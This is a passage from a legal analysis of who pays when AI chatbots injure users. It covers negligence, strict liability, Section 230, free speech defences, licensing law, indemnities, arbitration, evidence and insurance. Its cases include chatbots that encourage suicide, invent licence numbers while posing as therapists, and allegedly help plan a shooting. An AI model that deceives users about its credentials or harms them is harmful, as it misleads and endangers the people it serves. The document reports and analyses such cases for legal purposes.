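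A user might make this argument about an app that runs on a copy of an open-weight model the developer no longer supports. But no law requires the company hosting the copy to repeat the developer's warnings, and that company can test the model and write its own. Most courts outside California have rejected this kind of liability even for drugs. Conway cited one such decision, *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), when she held that similarity to Google's published technology was not enough. A developer that only publishes research therefore faces little risk of liability under *Novartis*.

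### Negligence with a malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan would rely mainly on negligence, partly because product liability leaves gaps. Product liability applies to commercial sales and distribution, so it may not cover a developer that posts a model's weights online without a business motive, even if the model's responses lead a teenager to hurt himself. If courts extended product liability to that developer, the rules would also cover a hobbyist who used the model in a free app. Under negligence, a jury can ask whether the developer and the hobbyist each took reasonable care.

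He admits that negligence can be costly to prove and proposes a malfunction doctrine to address this. It builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that ordinarily doesn't happen without it, such as a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. A plaintiff who showed that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take her case to the jury without other evidence of negligence. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful.

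Courts would have to define a malfunction. Ramakrishnan suggests counting behaviour that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation. Either definition would cover a chatbot that encourages suicide. The malfunction doctrine would also help plaintiffs who cannot find an expert witness, because many people who understand these models used to work for the developers and may still own shares in them or depend on them for access.

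The law professor Gabriel Weil favours strict liability because causation is hard to prove under negligence. If a developer carelessly skipped a round of safety tests, a user who sues must show that the tests would have revealed the problem and led the developer to fix it, which may be impossible with a system that nobody can interpret. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act was negligent because it raised the risk of a certain kind of accident, and an accident of that kind happened, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it.

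A second argument for strict liability goes back to *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling* (1944), in which a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand. Justice Roger Traynor wrote that an injured person can seldom identify the cause of a defect because she does not know the manufacturing process, and that the manufacturer can spread the cost of injuries among its customers. The first point applies more strongly to foundation models because even their developers largely cannot explain them.

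Ramakrishnan's main objection is that a developer earns only part of the benefit its model brings to the public, so it might withhold useful answers about health if it had to pay for every injury. He is open to strict liability for egregious malfunctions, where the behaviour itself strongly suggests carelessness, so the two positions are close in those cases.

Negligence and strict liability differ more on ordinary mistakes, such as ChatGPT Health's under-triage of asthma attacks in the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Careful doctors also make such mistakes, and no model is right every time, so a judge could reasonably refuse to call one a malfunction. The patient would then need evidence about the developer's testing. Strict liability would compensate her more reliably, but only if she could prove that this kind of answer made the product defective.

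### The therapy-app case under each rule

The user in the therapy-app case suffered a physical injury, so the economic loss rule does not bar her claims. She cannot bring a product liability claim against the clinician, because the clinician provides a service, so she must prove negligence instead. Her claims against the two companies depend on which rule the court applies.

| Rule | What she must prove against the app company | What she must prove against the developer |
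|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | It was careless with the system prompt, the filter or the testing | It was careless in training, testing or monitoring the model |
| Negligence with a malfunction doctrine | The app clearly malfunctioned | The model clearly malfunctioned, and the app's set-up does not explain it |
| Design defect, 1998 restatement | A reasonable alternative, such as a filter that reads the whole chat | A reasonable alternative for the model, or substantial participation in a defective integration |
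| Design defect, consumer expectations | The app was less safe than an ordinary user would expect | The model itself fell short of that standard, or the developer substantially participated in the integration |

She must also prove causation under every rule, though the malfunction doctrine might make courts more lenient about it.

If the app described a way for her to hurt herself, that would be a malfunction under either of Ramakrishnan's definitions. It would also be dangerous in almost any app, so she would have a good claim against the developer as well as the app company. The developer's best defence would be that the app company had removed the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it.

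The app company and the developer might each blame the other. California's Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had caused it. The court required everyone who had been responsible for him to explain what they had done. Courts have rarely extended that decision beyond hospitals, but it fits AI apps well because the app company has the system prompt and filter settings, the developer has the test results, and the user has none of this evidence.

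Suppose instead that the app told her she could safely skip her medication for a few nights, and she had a seizure. The advice is safe for some drugs and dangerous for others, so the malfunction is much less obvious. Her best claim is against the app company, which sold the product as therapy and could have blocked all advice about stopping medication at little cost. A claim against the developer would probably require evidence that the model often gave this advice without asking which drug the user was taking, and that the developer knew or should have found out.

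Strict liability is easier to justify for the app company than for the developer. The app company chose the product's purpose, made the promises and could test the finished product on the kind of person who would use it. The developer supplied a model for thousands of uses, and any fault on its part would mostly be a failure to test or to act on what it knew. A jury can judge such failures better under negligence, and the malfunction doctrine can cover cases in which the model's behaviour is plainly unacceptable.

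## Platform immunity and free speech defences

A company sued over its chatbot's advice may have two defences that do not depend on how careful it was. It can argue under Section 230, a federal statute from 1996, that somebody else provided the harmful words, or under the First Amendment that the government may not punish the words, whoever wrote them. Either defence could end a case before a jury hears anything about the company's safety testing.

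### The three conditions of Section 230

Section 230 protects a company from a claim if the company provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim treats it as the "publisher or speaker" of information, and another "information content provider" supplied that information. For example, if a man posts a lie about his neighbour on Facebook, she can sue him but not Meta.

An online chatbot probably meets the first condition, since the definition includes software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" for many users. The third condition is much harder to meet, because *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Two parties can therefore be content providers of the same text, and a company that helped to create it can lose the defence even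 if a user contributed most of it.

Courts had to limit the words "in part", because every website shapes its users' posts a little. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit asked whether the site had contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Roommates.com required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used the answers to match them, which allegedly broke housing discrimination law. The court denied the site immunity for the questions and the matching, but granted it for an open comments box where users wrote whatever they liked.

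Some claims avoid Section 230 because they concern a product's design and so do not meet the second condition. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of two young men who died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour blamed a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed. The Ninth Circuit let them sue because Snap could have designed a safer product without changing anything its users posted. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's attorney general bring design claims over Instagram, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta* (2026). The user in the therapy-app case could make a similar complaint about a crisis filter that reads only the latest message.

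In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a ten-year-old girl had died attempting the "Blackout Challenge", a choking dare she saw in a video TikTok recommended to her. The Third Circuit held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, even though a user had made the video. Other appeals courts have protected such recommendations, so *Anderson* matters most in Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, where federal trial judges must follow it.

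### Whether generated text is the company's own

The simplest argument against protecting AI companies is that their models write the text. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* points out that generative AI, unlike a search engine, is valuable because it produces new text. Some false statements, such as invented court cases, did not exist anywhere until a chatbot produced them, so a company cannot defend them by arguing that its model only remixes what other people wrote. The same argument would also excuse people, who rearrange words they have met before but are still responsible for what they say.

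Baran, Kim and Halberstadter argue for treating a model as a neutral tool because its output depends on what the user types and it works in the same way whether the user's purpose is lawful or not. This argument is fairly persuasive when a fraudster asks for a misleading advert and gets one, but much less so when a user asks for advice. A patient who describes her chest pain and later sues over the model's reassurance is suing over content she did not supply.

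Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote Section 230, side with the critics. Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI* reports that Cox thinks chatbots fall outside the protection, and Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI* says that in 2023 both men opposed extending it to them. Justice Neil Gorsuch made a similar remark that year in *Gonzalez v. Google*, as Stanford HAI notes. None of this binds a court, and judges give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote. But the statute's phrase "in whole or in part" supports the same conclusion.

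The closest ruling so far concerns advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026), investors said they lost money to a Chinese share scam advertised on Facebook, and that Meta's AI tool generated some of the false text and images. Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' prompts, but held that the language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over the same kind of scam, because those investors complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts.

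The *Bouck* investors won on Section 230, but in June Seeborg dismissed their suit because federal securities law bars state-law claims of this type. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to write the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes this as a common pattern, in which the argument that overcomes Section 230 defeats the rest of the claim. An injured patient faces less of this risk, because no similar statute bars an ordinary negligence suit over a chatbot's advice.

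No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 protects a chatbot's answer to a user. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called the status of generated output an open question in August. AI companies' conduct suggests they doubt the defence. OpenAI won *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a libel suit over an invented accusation of embezzlement, on other grounds, and Character Technologies relied on free speech when it asked Judge Conway to dismiss *Garcia*. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) finds courts increasingly reluctant to apply the statute to generative AI at an early stage.

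The defence has become less valuable even for companies that expect to win with it. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot appeal immediately when a trial judge rejects the defence. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling will lead to long and costly lawsuits. An AI company with an arguable defence may now have to hand over its test results before an appeals court considers that defence, which gives the company a stronger reason to settle.

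According to Stanford HAI, platform immunity could discourage safety training, because the more a developer trains a model to follow the developer's own preferences, the weaker its claim that the model's words belong to others. If courts already treat generated text as the company's own, a developer that cut back on safety training would make its model less safe and give up good evidence that it took care, all to preserve a defence that would probably fail anyway.

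### Advice, summaries and characters

The likely result depends on which words the claim is about and who produced them.

| Output | Developer | App company |
|---|---|---|
| A model's own medical advice | Probably not protected | Probably not protected, though it can argue that the developer provided the words |
| A summary of someone else's page | Probably protected for direct quotation; uncertain for an accurate paraphrase; probably not for errors the model adds | Much the same |
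| A "psychiatrist" character written by a user | Probably not protected for the model's replies | Probably protected for the user's description, but not for the replies |

When ChatGPT gives medical advice, OpenAI's own model generates the words. An app company that uses OpenAI's model, however, can argue that the words come from "another" content provider. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal judge held AOL immune for a column by Matt Drudge, although AOL had paid him to write it for its subscribers. An app company could say that it buys answers from a developer in much the same way.

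The comparison is weak for most therapy apps, because the app company writes a system prompt that shapes every reply. It is stronger for a company that passes questions to the model with almost no instructions. But even that company could face a design claim like the one in *Lemmon*, and the user could still sue the model developer over the model's reply.

Immunity is harder to judge when a chatbot summarises a web page. Suppose the page wrongly states that patients can stop a certain drug overnight. If the chatbot quotes the page and names it, the case resembles *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), in which the Sixth Circuit protected Google from liability for a search snippet that put the words "indecency with a child", from another case, next to a man's name. If the chatbot accurately paraphrases the page, the company can argue under *Roommates.com* that the dangerous part came from the page.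 If the page told patients to ask a doctor first and the chatbot left that out, the model created the danger.

*Anderson* might remove the protection even when a chatbot quotes a web page, since the model selects which page to show. However, the Third Circuit suggested that the result could differ if the girl in that case had found the video by searching for it. Asking a chatbot about a drug is similar to searching, so a patient's question might still fall within the protection.

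The user who creates a character and the model that plays it each write part of the text. A user who calls the character a "Doctor of psychiatry" has supplied that description, and the company hosting the character can compare its character-creation form to the open comments box in *Roommates.com*. The comparison fails if the company offers a ready-made "therapist" template. When a character invents a licence number, as in the chat behind Pennsylvania's suit, the model has generated the false claim. The user's description made such a claim more likely, but the company is still responsible "in part". If another developer supplies the model, it faces the same problem with the model's replies.

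Congress could settle these questions. Senator Josh Hawley's 2023 No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act would have removed Section 230 immunity for claims over conduct involving the use or provision of generative AI, but it failed after Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Fortune (2025). The bill would probably have changed little for a model's own advice. It would mainly have affected accurate summaries and user-written characters, where companies have a real argument for immunity. A narrower bill could exclude only model-generated text and leave the host protected for what users write.

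### Whether chatbot output is speech

Courts apply the First Amendment to damages awards as well as to statutes. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, think the First Amendment probably protects online services less than Section 230 does. It is also hard to combine with a Section 230 defence, because a company that calls a chatbot's answers its own protected expression can hardly say that someone else provided them. In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit relied on a Supreme Court decision that had treated platforms' choices about content as expression, and concluded that TikTok's recommendations were TikTok's own expression.

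Character Technologies avoided this problem in *Garcia* by relying on its users' right to receive speech. Judge Conway allowed this, comparing the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to argue for its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to video games and social media, which courts protect, without explaining how they were alike. She also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubt about whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI system.

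FIRE, a free speech group, argued in a brief that Conway had overlooked the consequences of her decision. Eric Goldman's blog stresses the qualifier "at this stage", which left the company free to raise the argument again. The case then settled. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that OpenAI has also raised a free speech defence, in a suit by the widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting.

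Peter Henderson, Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley argue that the First Amendment probably covers most text from models, in an article Henderson summarises in the Stanford HAI piece. Developers may express themselves through a model, and users have a right to read what it writes. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), for example, the Supreme Court struck down a law that held back communist propaganda sent from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. *Challenges for Foundation Model Liability and Regulatory Regimes* (2025) reports that legal scholars disagree about how far the protection extends.

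The argument from readers' rights is stronger. If a state forbade chatbots to explain its abortion law, the ban would harm people who wanted to know the law, whether or not anyone at the developer meant to say anything. But protection for speech would not defeat every injury suit, since doctors pay damages for careless advice even though that advice is speech.

### Licensing laws in the Supreme Court

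Licensing laws restrict what people may say to clients, and courts used to uphold them by treating professional advice as conduct or as a less protected kind of speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices California required in crisis pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court refused to recognise "professional speech" as a separate category. It kept two exceptions, under which states may require professionals to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about their services and may regulate conduct in ways that incidentally affect speech, such as by requiring surgeons to explain an operation's risks.

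The outcome then depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Strict scrutiny generally applies to rules based on what people say. Under that standard, a state must show that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. Under intermediate scrutiny, the rule must serve an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

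Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. A judge first blocked New York from enforcing its licensing rules against them. In *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the Second Circuit agreed that the rules restricted speech but held that they were content-neutral, so only intermediate scrutiny applied. Judge Lewis Kaplan dismissed the case on 6 March 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reproduces his reasoning. Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including its advice on when to raise each defence, but could not advise a particular person about her own case.

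Three weeks later the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only conversation in her work, challenged a state law that banned therapy meant to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court held, by eight votes to one, that the law as applied to her regulated speech by viewpoint, because she could support a client's identity but could not help a client who wanted to change it. It also held that calling her words "treatment" did not turn them into conduct. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had not examined the law strictly enough.

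Gorsuch, writing for the majority, distinguished Colorado's law from ordinary licensing and malpractice law. Licensing laws have traditionally set qualifications without regulating professionals' opinions. In a malpractice suit, the patient must prove that a breach of duty injured her, which restricts speech less than a rule that punishes a counsellor for expressing a view. Justice Elena Kagan, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, added that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise a "different and more difficult question". Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, arguing that states may regulate medical treatment even when it consists of speech.

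The decision may reach well beyond conversion therapy. Bloomberg Law expects it to affect other laws on medical practice (*Chiles Alters Trajectory for Professional Speech Cases*, 2026). The decision also casts some doubt on *Upsolve*. The New York think tank MI (2026) told the Supreme Court that both cases probably depended on whether a state can call a rule neutral because it applies based on a conversation's purpose. Upsolve had asked the Court to review the Second Circuit's decision, and in March McNamara and Sanz's *Supplemental Brief of Petitioners* (2026) informed the justices of Kaplan's dismissal.

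### What this means for AI therapy and legal advice

Laws against falsely claiming a licence are the safest from free speech challenges. States have long punished fraud, and a chatbot that invents a licence number makes a false statement of fact rather than expressing a viewpoint. California's AB 489 and Tennessee's law should mostly survive on that basis. Laws that restrict the use of a single word are more vulnerable. CIR, which represents two Louisiana counsellors, now cites *Chiles* against a law that forbids them to describe their work as "psychological". A company might similarly object if a state barred it from truthfully describing an app as based on a form of therapy.

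Illinois's law is more vulnerable to a free speech challenge because it bans the therapy itself unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can reply that the law is neutral between viewpoints and only requires practitioners to be qualified, which fits Gorsuch's description of traditional licensing. But the Court noted that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently passed only in 1976. States have regulated doctors for much longer, so a ban on AI medicine would be easier to defend on historical grounds than a ban on AI therapy.

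If a court applied strict scrutiny to Illinois's ban, the state would have to explain why milder rules would not work. A company challenging the ban could point to laws that require chatbots to disclose that they are software and refer suicidal users to a crisis line. Such disclosures are mostly factual and uncontroversial, so they fit an exception in *NIFLA*. Illinois would need good evidence that these rules fail to protect users, but nobody seems to have measured how well they work.

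Kaplan's decision supports the usual distinction between general legal information and advice on one person's case, but his reasoning fits software imperfectly. He upheld the rules partly because anyone may give individual advice after obtaining a licence, and because Upsolve's volunteers could qualify for an exemption with two semesters of law school and a lawyer's supervision. A model can't obtain a licence or qualify for that exemption, so for software without a lawyer the rules are an outright ban, which is harder to justify than a qualification requirement. The state could answer that the company may still have a lawyer review the advice.

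After *Chiles*, suits for injuries seem constitutionally safer than bans on AI advice. The patient who stopped her medication on a chatbot's advice must prove carelessness and causation, the kinds of requirement the Court said leave room for speech, whereas a state that bans AI therapy can fine an app company without proving either. The First Amendment may therefore lead states to hold companies liable after an injury instead of banning their services in advance, even though a ban might have prevented the injury.

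## How courts, contracts and insurance divide the loss between companies

When a suit gets past these defences, several parties often end up owing the injured person money. Suppose a jury in the therapy-app case finds the app company 50% at fault, the developer 30% and the clinician 20%. The user's loss is $2 million, but the app company can pay only $200,000 of its $1 million share. State law determines who bears the unpaid $800,000. Contracts and insurance policies may then shift the loss again.

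### Dividing fault

Under comparative fault, a jury assigns each party, including the injured person, a percentage of the blame. If the jury had found the user 10% at fault, her award would have been $200,000 lower. Many states bar a claim once the claimant's share passes about half, and a few, including North Carolina, generally bar it if she was at fault at all. Courts are often reluctant to count self-harm against a patient when the defendant had undertaken to protect her from it. This reluctance would help the user more against a company that advertised therapy than against the developer of a general model.

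If a court awards a user $2 million, the developer's share might be $1.4 million, the clinician's $400,000 and the app company's $200,000. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the user may collect the full $2 million from any one of them, and would probably choose the developer. The developer could then make the other two repay their shares, which is called contribution.

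Some states soften this result by dividing an uncollectable share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault. The developer and the clinician were at fault in a ratio of three to two, so the developer takes on $480,000 of the missing $800,000 and the clinician $320,000.

| Party | Share of fault | Pays under several liability | Pays under joint and several liability, with reallocation |
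|---|---|---|---|
| App company | 50% ($1 million) | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer | 30% ($600,000) | $600,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Clinician | 20% ($400,000) | $400,000 | $720,000 |
| User collects | | $1.2 million | $2 million |

Many states mix the two systems. Florida mostly uses several liability for negligence. Texas generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%, which would not help this user. Even if the jury had assigned 60% to the app company, only that company would have owed her the full damages, and it is the one party that cannot pay.

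California applies joint liability to economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and several liability to pain and suffering. If $800,000 of the user's loss was pain and suffering, an app company that cannot pay its half could leave her up to $400,000 short. But in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), a case about a bicycle with a defective fork, a California appeals court held that companies in a defective product's chain of distribution remain jointly liable for the whole loss. A user who proves that the model was a defective component of the app may therefore collect more than one who proves only that its developer was careless.

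Defendants can also blame parties who are not in court, and many states let a jury assign fault to those parties. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share of the damages, so a user who sues only the app company may be unable to recover the developer's share. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds little case law on dividing fault over medical AI, so lawyers negotiating settlements have few verdicts to guide them.

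### How contracts move the loss

Model developers use indemnities, which are promises to repay another party's losses, to protect themselves from claims over their customers' apps. The indemnities they give customers in return mainly cover intellectual property claims.

| Developer | Customer repays the developer for | Developer repays the customer for | Health and legal uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claims related to inputs, or to use that breaks its policies | Intellectual property claims | A qualified person must review individual advice |
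| OpenAI | Claims related to the customer's app or content, or to a breach of the agreement | Intellectual property claims | No tools that give others licensed advice without a professional |
| Google | Claims over the customer's data and applications, or misuse | Intellectual property claims | No clinical use of the Gemini API |

The table draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 text of OpenAI's services agreement and, for Google's indemnities, the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*. Under Anthropic's terms, an app company that builds on Claude can expect help if an answer infringes a copyright, but has no such promise if the answer injures a patient.

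OpenAI's clause is broad enough to override a jury's division of fault. If the app company were solvent, it would pay the user $1 million and the developer would pay her $600,000. The developer could then demand that money back from the app company, because her claim was related to the app. The app company would then bear the full $1.6 million, even though the developer was 30% at fault. The app company could object that many courts require clear wording before they make one party pay for another's negligence, and OpenAI's clause does not mention OpenAI's own negligence.

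When the app company is nearly bankrupt, the indemnity is worth little to the developer but can still reduce what the user recovers. If her $1 million claim and the developer's $600,000 claim shared the app company's $200,000 in proportion to their size, she would get $125,000. Under several liability, her total would fall from $1.2 million to $1.125 million.

The indemnity that app companies owe Anthropic is narrower, but it probably covers the therapy app. Anthropic requires human review when its model is used to assess or treat a mental health condition, and the app company's clinician sees only flagged chats. The company could argue that it offers wellness content, which is exempt from the rule, but that will be difficult if it advertised therapy. Anthropic could also argue that the indemnity covers any claim "related to" inputs, which include users' messages. Read literally, that wording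 would cover almost every injury from a chat. The app company would reply that the clause is meant for problems with the inputs themselves, such as stolen data.

Contracts cap what the companies can recover from each other. Anthropic limits each party's liability, including for negligence and strict product liability, to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. It also excludes indirect losses. OpenAI's cap is similar but does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The January 2026 version of its agreement keeps those exceptions, which ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes. Neither company's cap applies to indemnities.

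Suppose the app company has paid the user the full $2 million and spent $60,000 on the model last year. Without a contract, it could seek $600,000 in contribution from the developer. If the cap covers that claim, it can recover only $60,000.

California law governs most of Anthropic's contracts with business customers, and the state's supreme court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. An app company would need strong evidence to use that rule, such as internal messages showing that the developer meant to cause harm.

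In Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024), Michelle Mello advises large hospitals, which can bargain for better terms, to negotiate over disclaimers that shift liability to users.

Hyperdimensional proposes that AI systems negotiate liability contracts between developers and their customers, acting for both sides. A developer might promise a florist millions of dollars of protection and a hospital much less, because the hospital's use is riskier. Policymakers could set minimum terms, and developers who took part would be shielded from tort claims. A commenter objected that the hard cases involve injured people who have no contract with the developer. The essay suggests that the contracts include compensation for outsiders, but those people would not take part in the negotiation. If the developer and the hospital set the compensation too low, a patient who had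 lost her right to sue the developer would bear the rest of her loss.

### What developers forbid

On 29 October 2025, OpenAI barred the use of its services for "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice" unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Bloomberg Government reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request and that OpenAI said the chatbot's behaviour had not changed. Some lawyers had celebrated the rule as an end to legal advice from ChatGPT.

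That wording in OpenAI's terms arguably covered a patient who asked ChatGPT about her own pills. Oliver Roberts of the law firm Holtzman Vogel told Bloomberg that OpenAI could countersue a user who accused it of malpractice, because the user had broken the terms. A jury might find that argument hard to accept, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to answer health questions.

The November 2026 version of OpenAI's rule covers only tools that advise others, so a patient asking about herself no longer breaks it. OpenAI also forbids customers to suggest that an AI system holds professional credentials, or to automate high-stakes legal and medical actions without human review. An app company's opponents can use these rules as a list of precautions the company may have skipped.

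OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) state that its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any condition. Clinicians who use ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version for organisations, must verify its answers and may not rely primarily on them. They also may not use it to analyse medical images or heart tracings. These conditions closely match the FDA's criteria for exempt clinical software, so they may help OpenAI keep the product outside device regulation and defend itself in a malpractice case.

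Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) banned use for clinical practice, for medical advice and for anything that needs a device regulator's approval. The March 2026 version still barred clinical and device-regulated uses, according to a machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*. Under such a ban, an app company would break its contract by launching a diagnostic app. The ban would help Google argue that it never intended the use, but it would help less if Google knew about the app and kept selling the company access.

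### Why an injured outsider is usually not bound

A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. The therapy-app user accepted only the app company's terms, so the developer's liability cap does not reduce her claim. A patient whose doctor consults a model has usually not agreed to either company's terms.

A developer's contract can affect a patient's claim even if she is not bound by it. In *Sampson*, the heart-screening case, the clinic's licence did not bind the patient, but the court used it to decide what the developer had undertaken to do. A therapy-app developer could rely on its own terms in the same way if they required a clinician to review each reply. That argument would be weaker if the developer knew that no clinician was reviewing the replies.

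The app company may also try to protect the model developer by having users waive claims against both companies. Courts are wary of such waivers for essential services. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had required a patient to sign on admission. A court could treat a therapy app's waiver the same way, though the company would argue that nobody has to use the app. The proposed AI LEAD Act would ban some liability waivers.

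People who use Claude directly accept Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). In a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *User Indemnification of Anthropic Parties*, they promise to indemnify Anthropic for losses related to their own breach of the terms. Taken literally, the clause could require an injured user who had broken a rule to pay Anthropic's costs of defending against her claim. A court may well find that too one-sided to enforce against a consumer.

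### Arbitration

Anthropic and OpenAI both require business customers to use arbitration, which sends a dispute to a private decision-maker instead of a court. Anthropic's customers also give up jury trials and class actions. These clauses cover disputes between the developer and the app company, so the app's users can normally still sue the developer in court.

Her claim against the app company may have to go to arbitration if the company's terms require it. American courts generally enforce arbitration clauses against adults who had fair notice and clicked to accept. She would lose the chance of a jury trial, might get less evidence from the company and could appeal only on narrow grounds. Other users might never learn what she proved, because arbitration is usually private. A class-action waiver matters most for small losses. The tenant who lost $6,000, for example, may not find a lawyer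 willing to take her case on its own.

Some claimants can avoid arbitration. Children can usually cancel their contracts, and parents suing for their own losses may never have agreed to one. In California, a dead user's family can often bring a wrongful-death claim in court, although *Ruiz v. Podolsky* (2010) held that a patient's arbitration agreement with a doctor can bind the family in a malpractice case. An app company would find it hard to rely on that exception while saying that it does not practise medicine.

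Splitting the case can also cost the user money. Suppose her damages are $2 million. An arbitrator finds the app company 30% at fault, while a jury hearing her claims against the developer and the clinician puts the app company's share at 60%. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the arbitrator awards her $600,000 and the jury awards her $800,000. Even if everyone pays, she is $600,000 short, because the arbitrator and the jury each assigned most of the fault to defendants in the other proceeding.

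### The evidence and who holds it

To prove her case, the user needs the conversation, the exact model version, the system prompt in use that night, and the filter's settings. She may have only the conversation. The app company holds the prompt and settings, any documents the app retrieved, and the record of whether and when the filter flagged her chat. The developer may have received similar complaints from other customers.

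Timing matters most for the clinician's share. If the filter flagged the chat at 11.10 pm, the user was hurt at 11.30 and the clinician first opened the chat at 11.50, she may have been too slow. If the filter flagged it only at 11.45, she could not have prevented the injury, and her 20% share should go to someone else.

Chat records that could serve as evidence can disappear quickly. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI had to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ended, unless the law required it to keep the content or the customer agreed otherwise. Anthropic must promptly destroy a customer's confidential information on request, with exceptions for legal duties and automatic back-ups. If an app company goes out of business and closes its OpenAI account, OpenAI could therefore have to delete its copy of the chat within 30 days.

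The user's lawyer should write to all three parties at once and ask them to preserve their records. American courts expect anyone who anticipates a lawsuit to keep relevant evidence, and may penalise a company that destroys it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's confidentiality clauses both allow disclosures that the law requires, so they are not a serious obstacle. In 2025, a magistrate judge in the copyright litigation against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted.

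Even with the full log, an expert needs to run the same conversation many times on the same version of the model, because models choose their words partly at random. If 40 of 1,000 replies are dangerous, the user has evidence of a recurring fault. If the number falls to 5 when the expert removes the app company's system prompt, the prompt probably caused most of the dangerous replies, which supports giving the app company the larger share of fault. Neither test is possible if the developer has retired that version and will not run it again.

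Mello advises hospitals to record which model version and software package they use. She also expects a poor but opaque model to attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers will struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. An app company that keeps few logs is likely to face fewer lawsuits for the same reason, unless courts penalise it for the missing records.

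### Who has insurance

The clinician is the party most likely to have suitable insurance. Malpractice policies cover negligence in professional services, and most do not mention AI, so a therapist who misjudges a flagged chat is usually covered as she would be for any other mistake. A common limit in the United States is $1 million per claim, which would cover either the clinician's $400,000 share or the $720,000 she would owe after reallocation.

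This cover has gaps. An insurer may argue that reviewing chats for an app company is not the practice the therapist described in her application, or that she was treating users in states where she has no licence. Policies also commonly exclude liability that a professional has taken on by contract. If the therapist promised to indemnify the app company, she may have to pay with her own money. Lawyers' policies often exclude fines and sanctions, so a lawyer penalised for invented citations may have to pay the penalty herself.

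The app company is in a worse position. General liability policies cover bodily injury but often exclude professional services. Technology errors-and-omissions policies cover faulty software but often exclude bodily injury. If therapeutic advice from software leads to a user being physically hurt, the company may have no coverage under either policy, even if neither mentions AI.

Some insurers now exclude AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so an app company's cover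 depends on its own policy. W. R. Berkley has drafted a still broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which would apply to almost any use of AI.

Insurers worry most about one fault causing many claims at once. A flaw in a popular model could injure one user of each of 500 apps. If each claim were $2 million, the total would be $1 billion, and an insurer that covered many of those app companies would have to pay much of it in the same year. Ordinary malpractice claims are easier to insure because one therapist's mistake seldom makes another's more likely.

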